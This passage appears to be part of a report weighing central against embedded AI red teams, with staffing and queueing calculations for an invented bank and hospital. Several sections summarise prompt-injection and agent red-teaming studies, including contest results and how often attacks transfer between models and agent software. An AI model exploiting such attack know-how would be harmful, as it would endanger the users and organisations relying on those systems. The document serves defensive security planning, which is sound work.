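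*Enabling Security Champions* (Opdenbusch, 2025) reports that OWASP's advice on champions includes planning for personnel changes. For an embedded engineer, this would mean training a deputy (a champion in the same team would be an obvious choice) and keeping the threat model and records of past attacks where the deputy can use them.

Written material is not enough by itself. The team in Tuladhar and colleagues' study still used scripts written by former employees but had lost some of the knowledge behind them. The lead developer had no idea how one of them worked. The hospital's deputy should therefore run the attacks now and then while the engineer is still around to answer questions.

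That takes time away from other work. Eleanor Saitta, a security consultant, warns in Systems Structure's *How to Organize an Engineering Team So Security Work Happens* that teams with no spare time tend to become dependent on individuals, who take irreplaceable knowledge of the system with them when they quit. She thinks unplanned work, such as going back to look at suspicious code, takes 10 to 20% of an engineer's time in a healthy organisation. She thinks documenting how a system behaves and teaching colleagues should be planned. On that view, the hospital should schedule the deputy's practice like any other task.

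An organisation also needs to notice when the post is empty. UKHSA rates a team red if it has no security champion and amber if the champion is not actively involved. The hospital could rate its product teams the same way, based on their embedded engineers, and ask a central tester to cover any team rated red.

### When chores crowd out attacks

A security engineer in a product team is the natural person to ask about passwords, access rights, supplier questionnaires and audits. This work is useful, but it isn't red teaming. In Tuladhar and colleagues' study, compliance tasks took considerable effort, and team members called them "burning cycles".

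Opdenbusch lists conflicting responsibilities and lack of time among champions' obstacles. A full-time engineer has no features to build, but can still end up spending the whole week on routine tasks. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* recommends giving champions a narrow role at first and agreeing on how much time it will take. The hospital could likewise reserve two days of its engineer's week for attacks and have someone outside the product team check that the attacks happen.

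Another remedy is to make routine work easier for everyone else. Chrome's security team spent its early years responding to bug reports, then built tools that let other developers find and fix more bugs themselves. Building such tools takes time at the start, which a lone engineer may not have.

### When nobody checks the engineer's work

If the hospital's engineer never thinks to put an instruction inside an image, the assistant may go untested against that attack for years. Developers can correct the engineer on how the system works, as they did in Tuladhar and colleagues' study, but they are less likely to notice a missing attack. Apart from any pressure to go easy before a launch, the engineer may also come to share the team's assumptions and lose touch with new attack methods.

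Chrome deals with this partly by having several security engineers, who share responsibility for reviews. They have also met Google's central security team and other embedded teams at an annual gathering. A hospital with one engineer per system can't share reviews within a team, so someone outside the team has to check the engineer's work. In AWS's *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams*, product teams make their own security decisions, with or without embedded specialists, but the security team still has to validate those decisions.

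Regular meetings between engineers could also help, depending on what they do there. At one company that Opdenbusch studied, champions met every two weeks, but the meetings were mostly presentations and people asked few questions. The company switched to small groups working on their own projects, with a joint meeting every four weeks. The hospital's engineers could use such a group to attack each other's systems, which would give each system a second tester for a few days at a time.

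## How many people does each model need as systems are added?

Embedding an engineer in every product team makes staffing easy to predict, because each new system needs one more person. A central team grows more slowly, since several systems can share a tester. Its growth rate depends mainly on how often each system needs a red-team operation and how long each operation takes.

The numbers for the bank below are calculated from invented inputs, so they are more useful for seeing which inputs matter than for setting a budget.

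### The staffing formulas

The embedded model needs N people for N systems. The central team needs

N × k × (w + r) / h

people, rounded up, where:

- k is the number of operations per system each year
- w is the number of weeks of testing in one operation
- r is the relearning cost, the weeks a visiting tester spends getting to know the system before useful testing starts
- h is the number of usable weeks one tester has in a year.

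Multiplying the first three terms gives a year's work in tester-weeks, and dividing by h turns that into people.

Say the bank has eight high-risk systems, and each gets three operations a year with one tester per operation. An operation takes five weeks of testing, plus a week of relearning if the tester is a visitor. A tester works 44 weeks a year and spends four days out of five on operations, which comes to 35.2 weeks. The fifth day goes on tools, meetings and keeping up with new attacks.

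The central team has 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 weeks of work. At 35.2 weeks per tester, that comes to 4.1 testers, so the bank needs five central testers, compared with eight embedded engineers. If salaries are the same, embedding costs 60% more. With 16 systems, the bank would need nine central testers or 16 embedded engineers.

Three operations a year may be too few. Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major development, and suggests testing before and after the developers add safety measures and again after release. One new version could therefore require all three operations. The table shows how the bank's staffing changes as operations become more frequent.

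| Operations per system a year | Central team, 8 systems | Embedded, 8 systems | Central team, 16 systems | Embedded, 16 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 16 |

Once each system needs about six operations a year, embedding needs no more people than a central team. At that point one system takes up a visiting tester's whole year (35.2 / 6 is about 5.9), leaving no time for other systems. An embedded engineer can do up to seven five-week operations a year because they don't have to relearn the system. An eighth would require a second engineer.

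### What relearning costs

The bank's central testers spend 24 weeks a year on relearning, one week for each operation. That is a sixth of their operation time, or about two thirds of one tester's time. Without the relearning, four testers would be enough.

The one week allowed for relearning is a guess, and there seems to be no published measurement of relearning on AI systems. The central team would still need fewer people unless that guess is far too low. It would need six testers if relearning took three weeks and seven if it took five weeks, which is as long as the testing itself. The embedded model would need eight in either case.

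The time a tester needs to learn a system probably also varies a lot between visits. A tester who returns to the credit model after four months may need only a day or two to catch up, while someone new to it who must first learn how the bank decides who gets a loan could easily need more than a week.

### What the extra people do

The eight embedded engineers each spend 15 of their 35.2 usable weeks on operations, a utilisation of 43%. Together they have about 160 weeks left over, compared with 32 for the five central testers.

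Embedded engineers can use the 160 spare weeks for design reviews, threat modelling, fixes and retests, which the formula for the central team leaves out. If the bank wanted its central testers to do ten weeks of such work on each system every year, it would need seven testers. The embedded model would still need eight people, because they would already have time for this work. The formula therefore understates how many people the central team needs if the bank expects the same service from both models.

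### How long does a system wait?

Five testers have enough time for 24 operations a year, but product teams may not spread their requests evenly. If four teams ask in the same month and none in the next, some will have to wait, even though the testers have spare time over the year as a whole.

Queueing theory estimates these waits. Its simplest models assume that requests arrive at random and that durations follow an exponential distribution, which means that most operations are shorter than average and a few are much longer. The model for a single tester is called M/M/1. If ρ (rho) is the tester's utilisation, the average wait before an operation starts is

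average duration × ρ / (1 − ρ).

For an embedded engineer at the bank, the average wait is 5 × 0.43 / 0.57, or about 3.7 usable weeks. Because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, the wait grows faster as utilisation rises, from the length of one operation at 50% utilisation to the length of nine at 90%.

For a team that shares one queue, the calculation also needs the chance that every tester is busy when a request arrives. A formula called Erlang C gives it. The central team's workload, a, is 144 / 35.2 = 4.09, the average number of testers at work on operations. The calculation for five testers goes like this:

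1. Add up 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + a⁴/4!, which comes to 36.5.
2. Work out a⁵/5! × 5/(5 − a), which comes to 52.5.
3. Divide the second number by the sum of both. The result is 0.59, so 59% of requests have to wait.
4. Multiply by the average duration and divide by the spare testers: 0.59 × 6 / (5 − 4.09) is about 3.9 usable weeks.

The two waits are almost the same, although the central team has three fewer people and its testers are nearly twice as busy (82% against 43%). This is possible because a central tester who finishes early takes the next request from anywhere in the bank, while an embedded engineer with nothing to test can't help with another system's queue.

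A usable week is a share of one person's year, so it lasts about one and a half calendar weeks. The wait is about 5.7 calendar weeks for the central team and 5.5 for an embedded engineer. The central team also takes a usable week longer once it starts. From request to results, the average is 9.9 usable weeks with the central team and 8.7 with an embedded engineer.

The estimated wait for an embedded engineer is probably too high. Requests queue only if the product team asks for a second operation before the first is over, and the team might then add its latest changes to the current test instead.

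### Changing the assumptions

The near tie between 3.9 and 3.7 weeks depends on the bank's particular numbers. Small changes can break it in either direction.

| Change to the example | Central team's wait (usable weeks) | Embedded engineers' wait (usable weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Every operation takes exactly the average time | About 2.0 | 1.9 |
| One more central tester | 1.0 | 3.7 |
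| A ninth system, with no new central tester | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| Relearning takes two weeks instead of one | 27.4 | 3.7 |
| Three central testers handle five systems and two handle the other three | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Embedded engineers test three days a week instead of four | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Embedded engineers test two days a week | 3.9 | 57.7 |

The staffing formula doesn't show most of this. It gives five central testers for both eight and nine systems, but the ninth system triples the average wait. Increasing relearning from one week to two doesn't change the number of testers either, but it raises their utilisation to 95% and makes the average wait seven times as long. A queue this close to capacity takes years to reach its long-run average of 27 weeks, so the bank would see waits rise gradually and might not realise that it was short of staff.

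A sixth tester would prevent most of these problems. The wait would fall to one week in the original example and to about three weeks with the longer relearning, and the team would still have two fewer people than the embedded model needs. A bank that hires only the five testers the formula gives also can't absorb a resignation. The remaining four would have 140.8 usable weeks for 144 weeks of work, so the queue would grow until a replacement arrived.

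Larger central teams can run at the same utilisation with shorter waits. With 16 systems and ten testers, the team is as busy as the original team of five, but the average wait is 1.5 weeks. With nine testers, the number the formula gives, the average wait is 5.2 weeks.

The calculation assumes that any central tester can take any operation, which is doubtful for AI systems. Suppose five of the bank's systems use language models and three score people using tabular data, and no tester can handle both kinds. The central team then has two smaller queues, and the average wait more than doubles. The specialists can still learn from each other, but the team loses some of the benefit of sharing testers because they can't cover each other's operations.

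The main danger for embedded engineers is that other work takes up their testing time. Two days a week of protected testing time, the amount suggested for the hospital's engineer, comes to 17.6 weeks a year. Three operations need 15 weeks, which puts utilisation at 85% with nobody to share the queue, and in the long run the average wait would be over a year and a half. An engineer with only two days a week would have to run fewer or shorter operations.

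Requests may also be much less random than the model assumes. If a supplier withdraws a language model that all eight systems use, the bank may need to retest everything at once. Assuming every operation takes the average time, eight embedded engineers could start immediately and finish in five weeks. The central team could start on five systems immediately but would reach the other three six weeks later and finish after 12 weeks. If the bank had a fixed release date in eight weeks, those three systems would miss it. The average wait would be only 2.25 weeks, so a short average wait doesn't mean that every system will be tested in time.

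If the bank can instead spread its releases evenly through the year, neither model needs to have much of a queue. The central team then needs fewer staff with very little extra waiting, so coordinating release dates may be worth more to the bank than a sixth tester.

### An emergency department where separate queues did better

The case for sharing also assumes that people work at the same speed whichever queue they serve. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013) tested this in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, using records of 231,081 patients from 2007 to 2010 in the emergency department of a 162-bed hospital in northern California. The department changed its queues partway through that period.

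Before August 2008, patients in the main area waited in one shared queue. When a bed became free, a nurse gave it to the most urgent patient and assigned the next doctor in a fixed rotation. Afterwards, the nurse assigned each patient to a doctor on arrival, using the same kind of rotation. Each doctor also got six beds, two hallway trolleys and two nurses, and could see on screen which of their patients were in the waiting room.

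Song and colleagues compared the main area with an area for minor cases, which kept its shared queue throughout. They measured how much more the main area changed than the minor area. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both areas equally. They also adjusted for how ill the patients were, which doctor treated them and how busy the department was.

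The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (2015) reports that separate queues cut the average stay by 17% and the average wait by 9%, relative to the comparison area. An average patient of medium severity spent 39 minutes less in the department but waited only four minutes less. The 2013 working paper estimated a smaller reduction in the stay, of 10% or 32 minutes.

Most of the gain, then, came after the doctor had started. In interviews and observations, the researchers found that doctors with their own queues took more ownership of their patients and beds. Freeing a bed now helped a doctor's own next patient. Under the old system, a doctor who slowed down near the end of a shift could leave more of the shared queue to colleagues. After the change, doctors discharged patients faster just before they stopped receiving new ones, which fits this explanation.

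The working paper also found no significant change in how often doctors ordered X-rays or admitted patients to the hospital, and that deaths in the emergency department fell. These are fairly crude measures of quality, but the results make it less likely that doctors saved time by giving worse care.

This is good evidence that a shared queue can make people work more slowly, but weaker evidence for embedding security engineers.

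The old queue lacked one of the main advantages of sharing because the rotation ignored workload, so a patient could go to a busy doctor while another doctor was free. The published paper calls this a "fairness constraint", and both systems had it. A red-team lead would normally give the next operation to whoever was available, as the Erlang C calculation assumes. The hospital therefore had less to lose by separating its queues than the bank would.

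The doctors also had more control than an embedded engineer usually does. They managed their own beds and could follow up with a nurse or about a scan. An embedded engineer can't make developers hand over a working test version or prioritise a fix over a new feature. A central tester, meanwhile, already has one clear assignment for several weeks, which may provide some of the ownership that the doctors lacked under the old system.

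Staffing didn't change in the emergency department, whereas the bank's embedded model adds three people. A closer parallel would be to keep five central testers and give each a separate share of the systems. The table applies the same queueing model to this arrangement.

| Five testers at the bank | Average wait (usable weeks) | Average time from request to results (usable weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
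| One shared queue | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Separate queues, no other change | 27.0 | 33.0 |
| Separate queues, no relearning | 10.7 | 15.7 |
| Separate queues, no relearning, testing 17% faster | 5.4 | 9.6 |

With the same staff, separate queues make sense for the bank only if they save a lot of time elsewhere. Returning to the same systems would have to eliminate relearning, and ownership would have to shorten testing by about 17%, just for the two arrangements to perform almost equally. The 17% is how much ownership shortened the average hospital stay in emergency medicine, and nobody knows whether ownership would speed up a red-team operation at all.

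The emergency department also had idle capacity at first. One doctor recalled patients sitting in the waiting room while a bed was free. The doctors sometimes broke the rules to help a colleague. When one doctor got three critical patients in a row, two others took a patient each. Embedded engineers could help each other in the same way during a rush, but only if their managers let them work for another team.

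### How large are real exercises?

Six weeks of one person's time may be much too little for some operations. Ofcom worked out the staff time for a fictional red-team exercise at a large social media service used mainly by children. The service wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and the red team tests whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders.

| Role | People | Total person-days |
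| --- | --- | --- |
| AI specialist | 1 | 38 |
| Specialist in the harm | 1 | 33 |
| Technologists | 10 | 72 |
| Total | 12 | 143 |

At five days a week, 143 person-days is 28.6 person-weeks, nearly five times the effort in the bank's example. If all the bank's operations were this large, a central team would need 20 people. Each system would need about 86 weeks of work a year, so the embedded model would need three people per system, or 24 in total, before counting any time they saved by knowing their system. The central team's staffing advantage would be much smaller.

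A single embedded engineer would have just enough time for one such exercise a year, but probably couldn't carry it out alone. In one phase, ten technologists each spend five days running the attacks with automated tools. The exercise also needs someone who understands eating disorders. A central team could provide the ten technologists more easily, although a team of five would still have to borrow some.

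The first three phases, in which the team assembles, sets its objectives and develops scenarios, take 43 of the 143 days. Some of that time is spent on relearning, such as finding out what the chatbot can do and who will use it. An embedded engineer would still have to do the rest. Relearning therefore takes less than 30% of the effort in this example, and the bank's figure of one week in six is plausible.

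Ofcom's estimate is for a service's first exercise, and it expects costs to fall with practice. It leaves out computing, which it thinks would add little for most services, and the cost of fixing whatever the testers find. It also gives no total in money. Ofcom notes that no firm publishes the full cost of a red-team exercise, though a few have disclosed parts of it:

- OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently for about $100 an hour. That works out at $50,000 to $200,000 in fees, without the time of OpenAI's own staff.
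- Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2, of whom only about 20 were employees on its internal team.
- Google's AI Red Team exercises typically last between one and a half and three months.

The first two involved general-purpose models with very wide uses, so a bank's hiring filter should need much less. Google's figure is easier to apply. If an operation took one of the bank's testers three months, or 13 weeks, three operations a year on each system would be more than one embedded engineer could handle. The bank would need two engineers per system, 16 in all, or a central team of ten. The central team is smaller because the bank rounds up to a whole number of engineers only once, rather than for every system.

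Long operations can also be hard on the tester. One Ofcom interviewee said that red teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content. An engineer testing a system alone may need relief well before five weeks are up if it produces disturbing material, and the formulas don't account for this.

### How many security specialists do companies have?

The *Building Security In Maturity Model* (BSIMM) is a regular survey of companies' software security programmes. It covers ordinary software. Participating companies use it to manage their own programmes, so they are probably more serious about security than most. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations, but the most recent detailed staffing ratios available are in Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), which covers 130.

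| Full-time software security staff per 100 developers | Average | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All firms | 3.87 | 1.38 |
| Firms with fewer than 700 developers | 6.19 | 2.33 |
| Firms with 700 or more developers | 1.61 | 0.69 |

The median is the better guide because a few firms with unusually many specialists pull up the average. Without the top ten, the overall average drops to 2.09. Larger firms have fewer specialists per developer. This may be because specialists can share work, but tighter budgets or better tools could also explain it. Some of the firms keep their specialists together and others spread them out, so the ratios don't show which model needs fewer people.

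*BSIMM14* covers 3,600 full-time security specialists and about 270,000 developers, or 1.3 specialists per 100 developers. The same survey also includes 7,500 security champions, who have other jobs. Counting them raises the total to 11,100 security professionals and the ratio to 4.1 per 100. Black Duck repeated the 11,100 and 270,000 figures when it announced the next edition.

Both of the bank's options need a lot of people by the standards of *BSIMM14*, where the median security group has 8.5 people and the median firm has 121 applications. Embedding an engineer in each of eight AI systems would use almost all of a group that size, and a central team would use more than half. High-risk systems deserve more attention than an average application, but a bank with a typical security group would have to hire for either model.

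Companies also could not put a specialist on every piece of software. The *BSIMM16* firms have 223,700 developers and about 91,200 applications, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*. That is about two and a half developers per application, so giving each application its own specialist would mean hiring about two specialists for every five developers. The embedded model is realistic only if the organisation picks a small number of systems that need it.

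Embedding security specialists widely would still require many more of them. Manuel Pais, in *How to Design Teams to Bridge the Security Gap*, estimates that an organisation with 100 developers would need nine extra security people. He starts from a survey that found one security specialist per 100 developers, and assumes that putting at least one in every product team of seven to nine people would bring the ratio close to one in ten. Starting from the *BSIMM14* median of 1.38 per 100 developers would barely change the estimate.

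The estimate of nine hires covers all of an organisation's product teams, whatever the risk of their products, and comes from simple arithmetic on a software vendor's blog. It counts hires on top of existing security staff, whereas the bank's gap of three people is the difference between two models that the bank would staff properly from the start. Pais expects recruitment to be slow and expensive, and suggests sending the most experienced specialists to the riskiest products first. He also wants specialists to do non-security work when their team needs it, so nine hires would provide less testing than nine full-time testers. When the bank's engineers lost one of their four testing days a week, the wait more than doubled.

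## How much expertise does each model duplicate or lose?

Embedding duplicates attack knowledge, because every embedded engineer has to keep up with the same new attacks. Testers on a central team lose knowledge of each system between tests and have to relearn it when they return. With the bank's numbers, the central team spends more time learning, but plausible changes to those numbers reverse the result.

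Attack knowledge includes knowing that language models have difficulty distinguishing instructions from the material they process, and knowing which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that basic tricks often work as well as attacks that need heavy computation and full access to the model. A tester can use this knowledge on the bank's chatbot and later on another language-model system.

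System knowledge is more local. At the bank, a tester might need to know that the credit model treats a blank employer field as unemployment, or that developers turned off a filter last spring because it kept blocking Polish surnames. A tester could not learn either fact by reading about AI attacks.

Many findings require both attack knowledge and system knowledge. For example, researchers have reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces. A red team needs attack knowledge to know about this method, and it needs system knowledge of how the bank's chatbot sends its replies to tell whether the method would work there.

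Attack knowledge can also fail to reach the people who need it. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, which OpenAI then patched. Google later released models with the same weakness. This could also happen within one bank if eight embedded engineers rarely talk to each other.

### The sum for eight systems

Suppose each tester at the bank spends four weeks a year keeping up with new attacks. The bank already sets aside one day in five, or 8.8 weeks a year per person, for tools, meetings and new attacks. The four weeks come out of that time, so they don't change how many people the bank needs.

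| Weeks of learning a year | Eight embedded engineers | Five central testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack knowledge | 8 × 4 = 32 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Relearning systems | 0 | 24 × 1 = 24 |
| Total | 32 | 44 |

The central team spends 12 weeks more, which is far less than the 132 extra weeks of working time the bank gains by employing three more people. Duplicated learning is therefore a weak reason for choosing either model. The inputs are also invented, and the result is sensitive to them.

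| Change to the example | Embedded engineers (weeks) | Central team (weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 32 | 44 |
| Two operations per system a year instead of three | 32 | 28 |
| One operation per system a year | 32 | 16 |
| Relearning takes half a week instead of one | 32 | 28 |
| Attack knowledge takes eight weeks per person | 64 | 64 |
| Two embedded engineers leave each year, and each replacement spends six weeks learning the system | 44 | 44 |

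The number of operations matters most, because it determines how many central testers the bank needs and how often they relearn a system. With two operations per system, three testers are enough. Cutting relearning to half a week would reduce the team to four, and is realistic if the same tester returns to the same system each time. Systems would then wait longer for a tester, because the bank could no longer send whoever is free.

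The last row favours the central team, because new central testers would also be slower than average on their first visits. But it does show that embedded engineers need time to learn a system, and that the bank has to spend that time again on a replacement when they leave.

### Why the hours leave out depth

Eight engineers who each follow the news alone will mostly read about the same attacks. Together, they may learn little more in their 32 weeks than one of them would in four. Central testers can divide the subject, with one following attacks on agents and another following scoring models, and then ask each other for help. If they divide it well, their 20 weeks cover much more than the engineers' 32.

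The central team's relearning has the same problem. It takes 24 weeks a year, or three weeks per system, split across three visits. An embedded engineer works on one system all year and will know things about it that a visitor doesn't have time to find out.

People also differ widely in skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents follow planted instructions. The researchers found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of those groups each came from a single person.

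*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found a similar concentration in a contest to trick an AI payment agent. When Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 current models, every payment to a forbidden recipient came from 24 of 790 sessions, and nearly half came from one session. He works for the company behind the payment check that the study tests, but that has little bearing on this result.

If a bank with eight high-risk AI systems hires a tester who excels in red-teaming contests, a central team can send that person to all eight, whereas an embedded tester would work on only one. But success in these contests depends mostly on knowledge of attacks, so contest results can't be used to estimate how much a less gifted tester gains from knowing a system well.

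### Allen's model: group by speciality or by project?

Research laboratories have faced a similar choice for decades. Allen (1986) argues in *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity* that engineers keep up with their speciality mainly by talking to colleagues who share it. Grouping engineers by speciality makes this easy, but makes it hard to coordinate projects that need several specialities. Grouping them by project solves the coordination problem but cuts them off from their field. Aerospace and electronics companies faced this trade-off in the 1960s and 1970s.

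Allen uses three factors to decide between them:

- **How fast knowledge changes:** the faster a speciality moves, the stronger the case for grouping by speciality.
- **How long a person's assignment lasts:** long assignments also favour grouping by speciality, because the engineer has more time to fall behind.
- **How closely the parts of the work depend on each other:** close dependence favours grouping by project.

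Most managers do the opposite of what the advice on assignment length recommends. According to Allen, they usually leave engineers in their departments for projects of six months or a year, and form a separate team for projects that will run several years. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare repeat the criticism and add that managers, except for seasoned project managers, usually ignore interdependence too.

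AI red teaming changes quickly, which favours a central team, at least for language models. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls AI security evaluation "a continuously moving target". Even within one family of models, attacks quickly become less effective. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks from OpenAI's automated red-teamer succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Attacks on a credit model that scores rows of figures probably change more slowly, so an engineer could stay with such a model for longer without falling behind.

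Assignment length also favours a central team. Allen worries most about assignments with no end date, such as an embedded engineer's job. A central tester on a six-week operation can sit with the product team throughout and still keep up with the field, because the assignment is short.

Testers need to work more closely with developers on some systems than on others. Testing a finished chatbot from the outside requires little coordination. For the hospital's triage assistant, a change to its standing instructions can undo a fix made elsewhere, so the tester needs to know what changed that week, which favours an embedded engineer.

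The triage assistant scores high on all three factors, so the factors conflict, and Allen gives no numbers for weighing them against each other. He bases the three-factor model on studies in which better-performing engineers and teams got more from colleagues inside their own organisation, but he doesn't test the model itself. His subjects also designed products rather than attacking them as red-teamers do.

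A lone engineer now also has sources that Allen's engineers lacked forty years ago. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten attacks on chatbots circulate widely on online forums, so an embedded engineer can read about a new attack the day someone posts it, though there may be nobody nearby to discuss it with. Allen had expected computers to help more with coordination than with specialist knowledge, because engineers learned little from the written word.

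Allen's teaching slides, *Knowledge Management*, describe moving people as the most effective way to move knowledge, and documents as a supplement at best. If that holds for red teaming, rotating a tester from the chatbot to another system will spread a new method better than a written report would.

### Do attacks carry over from one system to another?

Shared attack knowledge is valuable only if attacks that work on one system help a red team test another. The best evidence on this comes from public competitions, but these cover agents built on language models, so they don't show whether attacks transfer to the bank's credit model.

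*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get agents to break their rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The agents used 22 models in 44 scenarios. Most attacks were specific to one model and one kind of violation, but some worked much more widely. One template succeeded on 33% to 58% of the violations tested on each of five models. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share of attacks that work across models at 15% to 50%.

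Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest that produced 8,648 successful attacks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They reran 2,679 of these attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Entrants could adapt a successful attack from one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

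This suggests that a central team learns most from its hardest targets. If the bank's chatbot runs on a resistant model and an internal assistant runs on a weak one, attacks on the chatbot will probably help with testing the assistant, but not the other way round. An engineer embedded with the assistant could therefore report many findings that are of little use to the others.

Other experiments found much less transfer. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had AI attackers look for weaknesses in three models, then replayed 62 successful attacks. These worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had first beaten and 11.8% on the other two. In Uchibeke's contest, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one of the 14 models when he replayed the full conversations, and none beat more than five. On average, an attack that beat one model beat fewer than one of the other 13. His study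 covers only payments, and other tasks might give different results.

### Same model, different weaknesses

The bank's systems also differ in the software around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that, in Microsoft's experience, applications built on the same model can be open to very different attacks. Several experiments from 2026 support this.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 456 attacks that had succeeded on agents in one piece of software and repeated them in two others, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 of them, or 22.4%, still worked.

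That probably overstates the effect of the software. Attacks on language models don't work every time, and about a third of Jain and colleagues' replays failed even when nothing had changed. More than half of the replays in *INFUSE* used GPT-4o-mini, which completed only about 14 to 21% of its tasks in the new software, so some attacks may have failed because the agent could do so little there.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this second problem in *Harness Matters*, a study of agents that browse the web. They gave each agent a harmless version of every task, and counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could do that version. The software, the model and the combination of the two all still had a significant effect on security.

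How much the software around a model affects attack success varies. *ClawSafety* (2026) found that attacks on the same model succeeded 40.0% of the time in one agent framework and 48.6% in another, and that the weakest point also changed. Jain and colleagues ran a contest in which every defender used the same model but wrote their own software around it. Attack success differed by 26.5 percentage points between defenders.

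| Replayed attacks | What changed | Share that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% |
| Jain and colleagues | The model | 11.8% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that beat the most resistant model | The model | 44–81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, tried on the most resistant model | The model | 0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The software around the model | 22.4% |

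These figures measure whether an attack works again with the same wording. A human tester would adapt the attack, so the figures probably understate how useful attack knowledge is. But adapting an attack takes knowledge of the system, and there are limits to how well methods transfer. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each of three kinds of agent, those that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list.

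How much the bank gains from a central red team depends largely on how similar its systems are. If five of them are assistants built on related models, a central tester will have useful ideas for attacking each one from work on the others. If the systems have little in common, less of that knowledge carries over and the tester needs more time to relearn each system.

### Can one engineer cover everything?

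An embedded engineer needs to understand both AI attacks and conventional security, two fields that have developed largely separately. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often fail to work out who would realistically attack a system, have weak procedures for reporting faults, and rely on tools that are mostly leftover research code. They say conventional teams have decades of practice in all three areas but are less prepared for systems that fail unpredictably and whose developers can't explain the failures.

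Sinha and colleagues propose combining conventional and AI expertise by adding AI specialists to conventional teams or conventional specialists to AI teams. They acknowledge that some people think AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity habits would hold back AI red teaming. They reply that attackers take the easiest route, whichever kind of component it goes through. That's a good argument for testing both kinds of component, but it doesn't require each tester to be able to test both.

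One capable engineer could probably learn enough of each field to run a routine operation, but excelling at both is much harder, especially for someone who also has to keep up with changes to the product. The bank could hire engineers with different strengths for its eight teams, but the chatbot team might then get the conventional expert while the credit model team gets the person who is good with prompts. A central lead can assign two testers with different skills to the same operation.

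Neither a central nor an embedded red team covers every specialist field. Microsoft's team needed subject experts, partly because language models are less reliable judges of medical content than of hate speech. At the hospital, a security engineer could show that a hidden sentence moves a patient down the queue, but a clinician would have to judge whether the delay was dangerous. Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists where an AI model might help someone make a weapon.

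Languages are a partial exception. The final stage of training for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models was only in English, but in tests their safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It is less clear whether this holds for languages with little training data. A red team also still needs someone who can recognise insults and threats that depend on local culture.

The hospital's embedded engineer has the advantage of working near nurses and doctors, and can ask them what an odd result means. A central team can more easily share outside specialists. If each of the bank's eight systems needs the same specialist for two weeks a year, the total is 16 weeks, enough for a regular part-time contract. A single product team would have to find someone for only two weeks.

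### When duplication helps

Employing two people with the same knowledge is wasteful if they only read the same bulletins, but it can be worth the money if they test the same system and find different faults.

Jain and colleagues measured something close to this with AI attackers. Against three defending models, the best single attacker found 15, 16 and 24 successful inputs. Three different attackers together found 25, 30 and 53, or 1.7 to 2.2 times as many. However, they made three times as many attempts, and the study doesn't report what the best attacker would have found with that many. It also counts two differently worded inputs as two successes, even if both exploit the same weakness. The benefit of using different attackers is therefore uncertain, and may be smaller for human testers who trained together.

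Overlap also gives a rough idea of how many faults both testers missed. Suppose two people test the bank's chatbot separately. One finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second tester therefore found 40% of the first tester's faults. If the second tester also found 40% of all the faults, the eight are 40% of the total, so there are 20 faults. The two testers found 14 between them, so about six remain.

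The estimate assumes that the testers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find, and neither is quite true. Obvious faults turn up on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low, so the bank should treat six as a minimum. With only one tester, the bank could not make this estimate.

Duplicated system knowledge also limits the damage from resignations. Several people in a rotating team have usually tested each system, so losing one of them does less harm than losing an embedded engineer, although none of them may know the system very well.

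If the bank sends a different tester to the credit model each time, it pays for a few extra days of learning, but the new tester hasn't already decided which parts are safe. A fresh view may be worth those days for a system that determines who gets a mortgage, though for a low-risk system it would make more sense to send back the tester who already knows it.

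## How independent are the testers, and what do laws and standards require?

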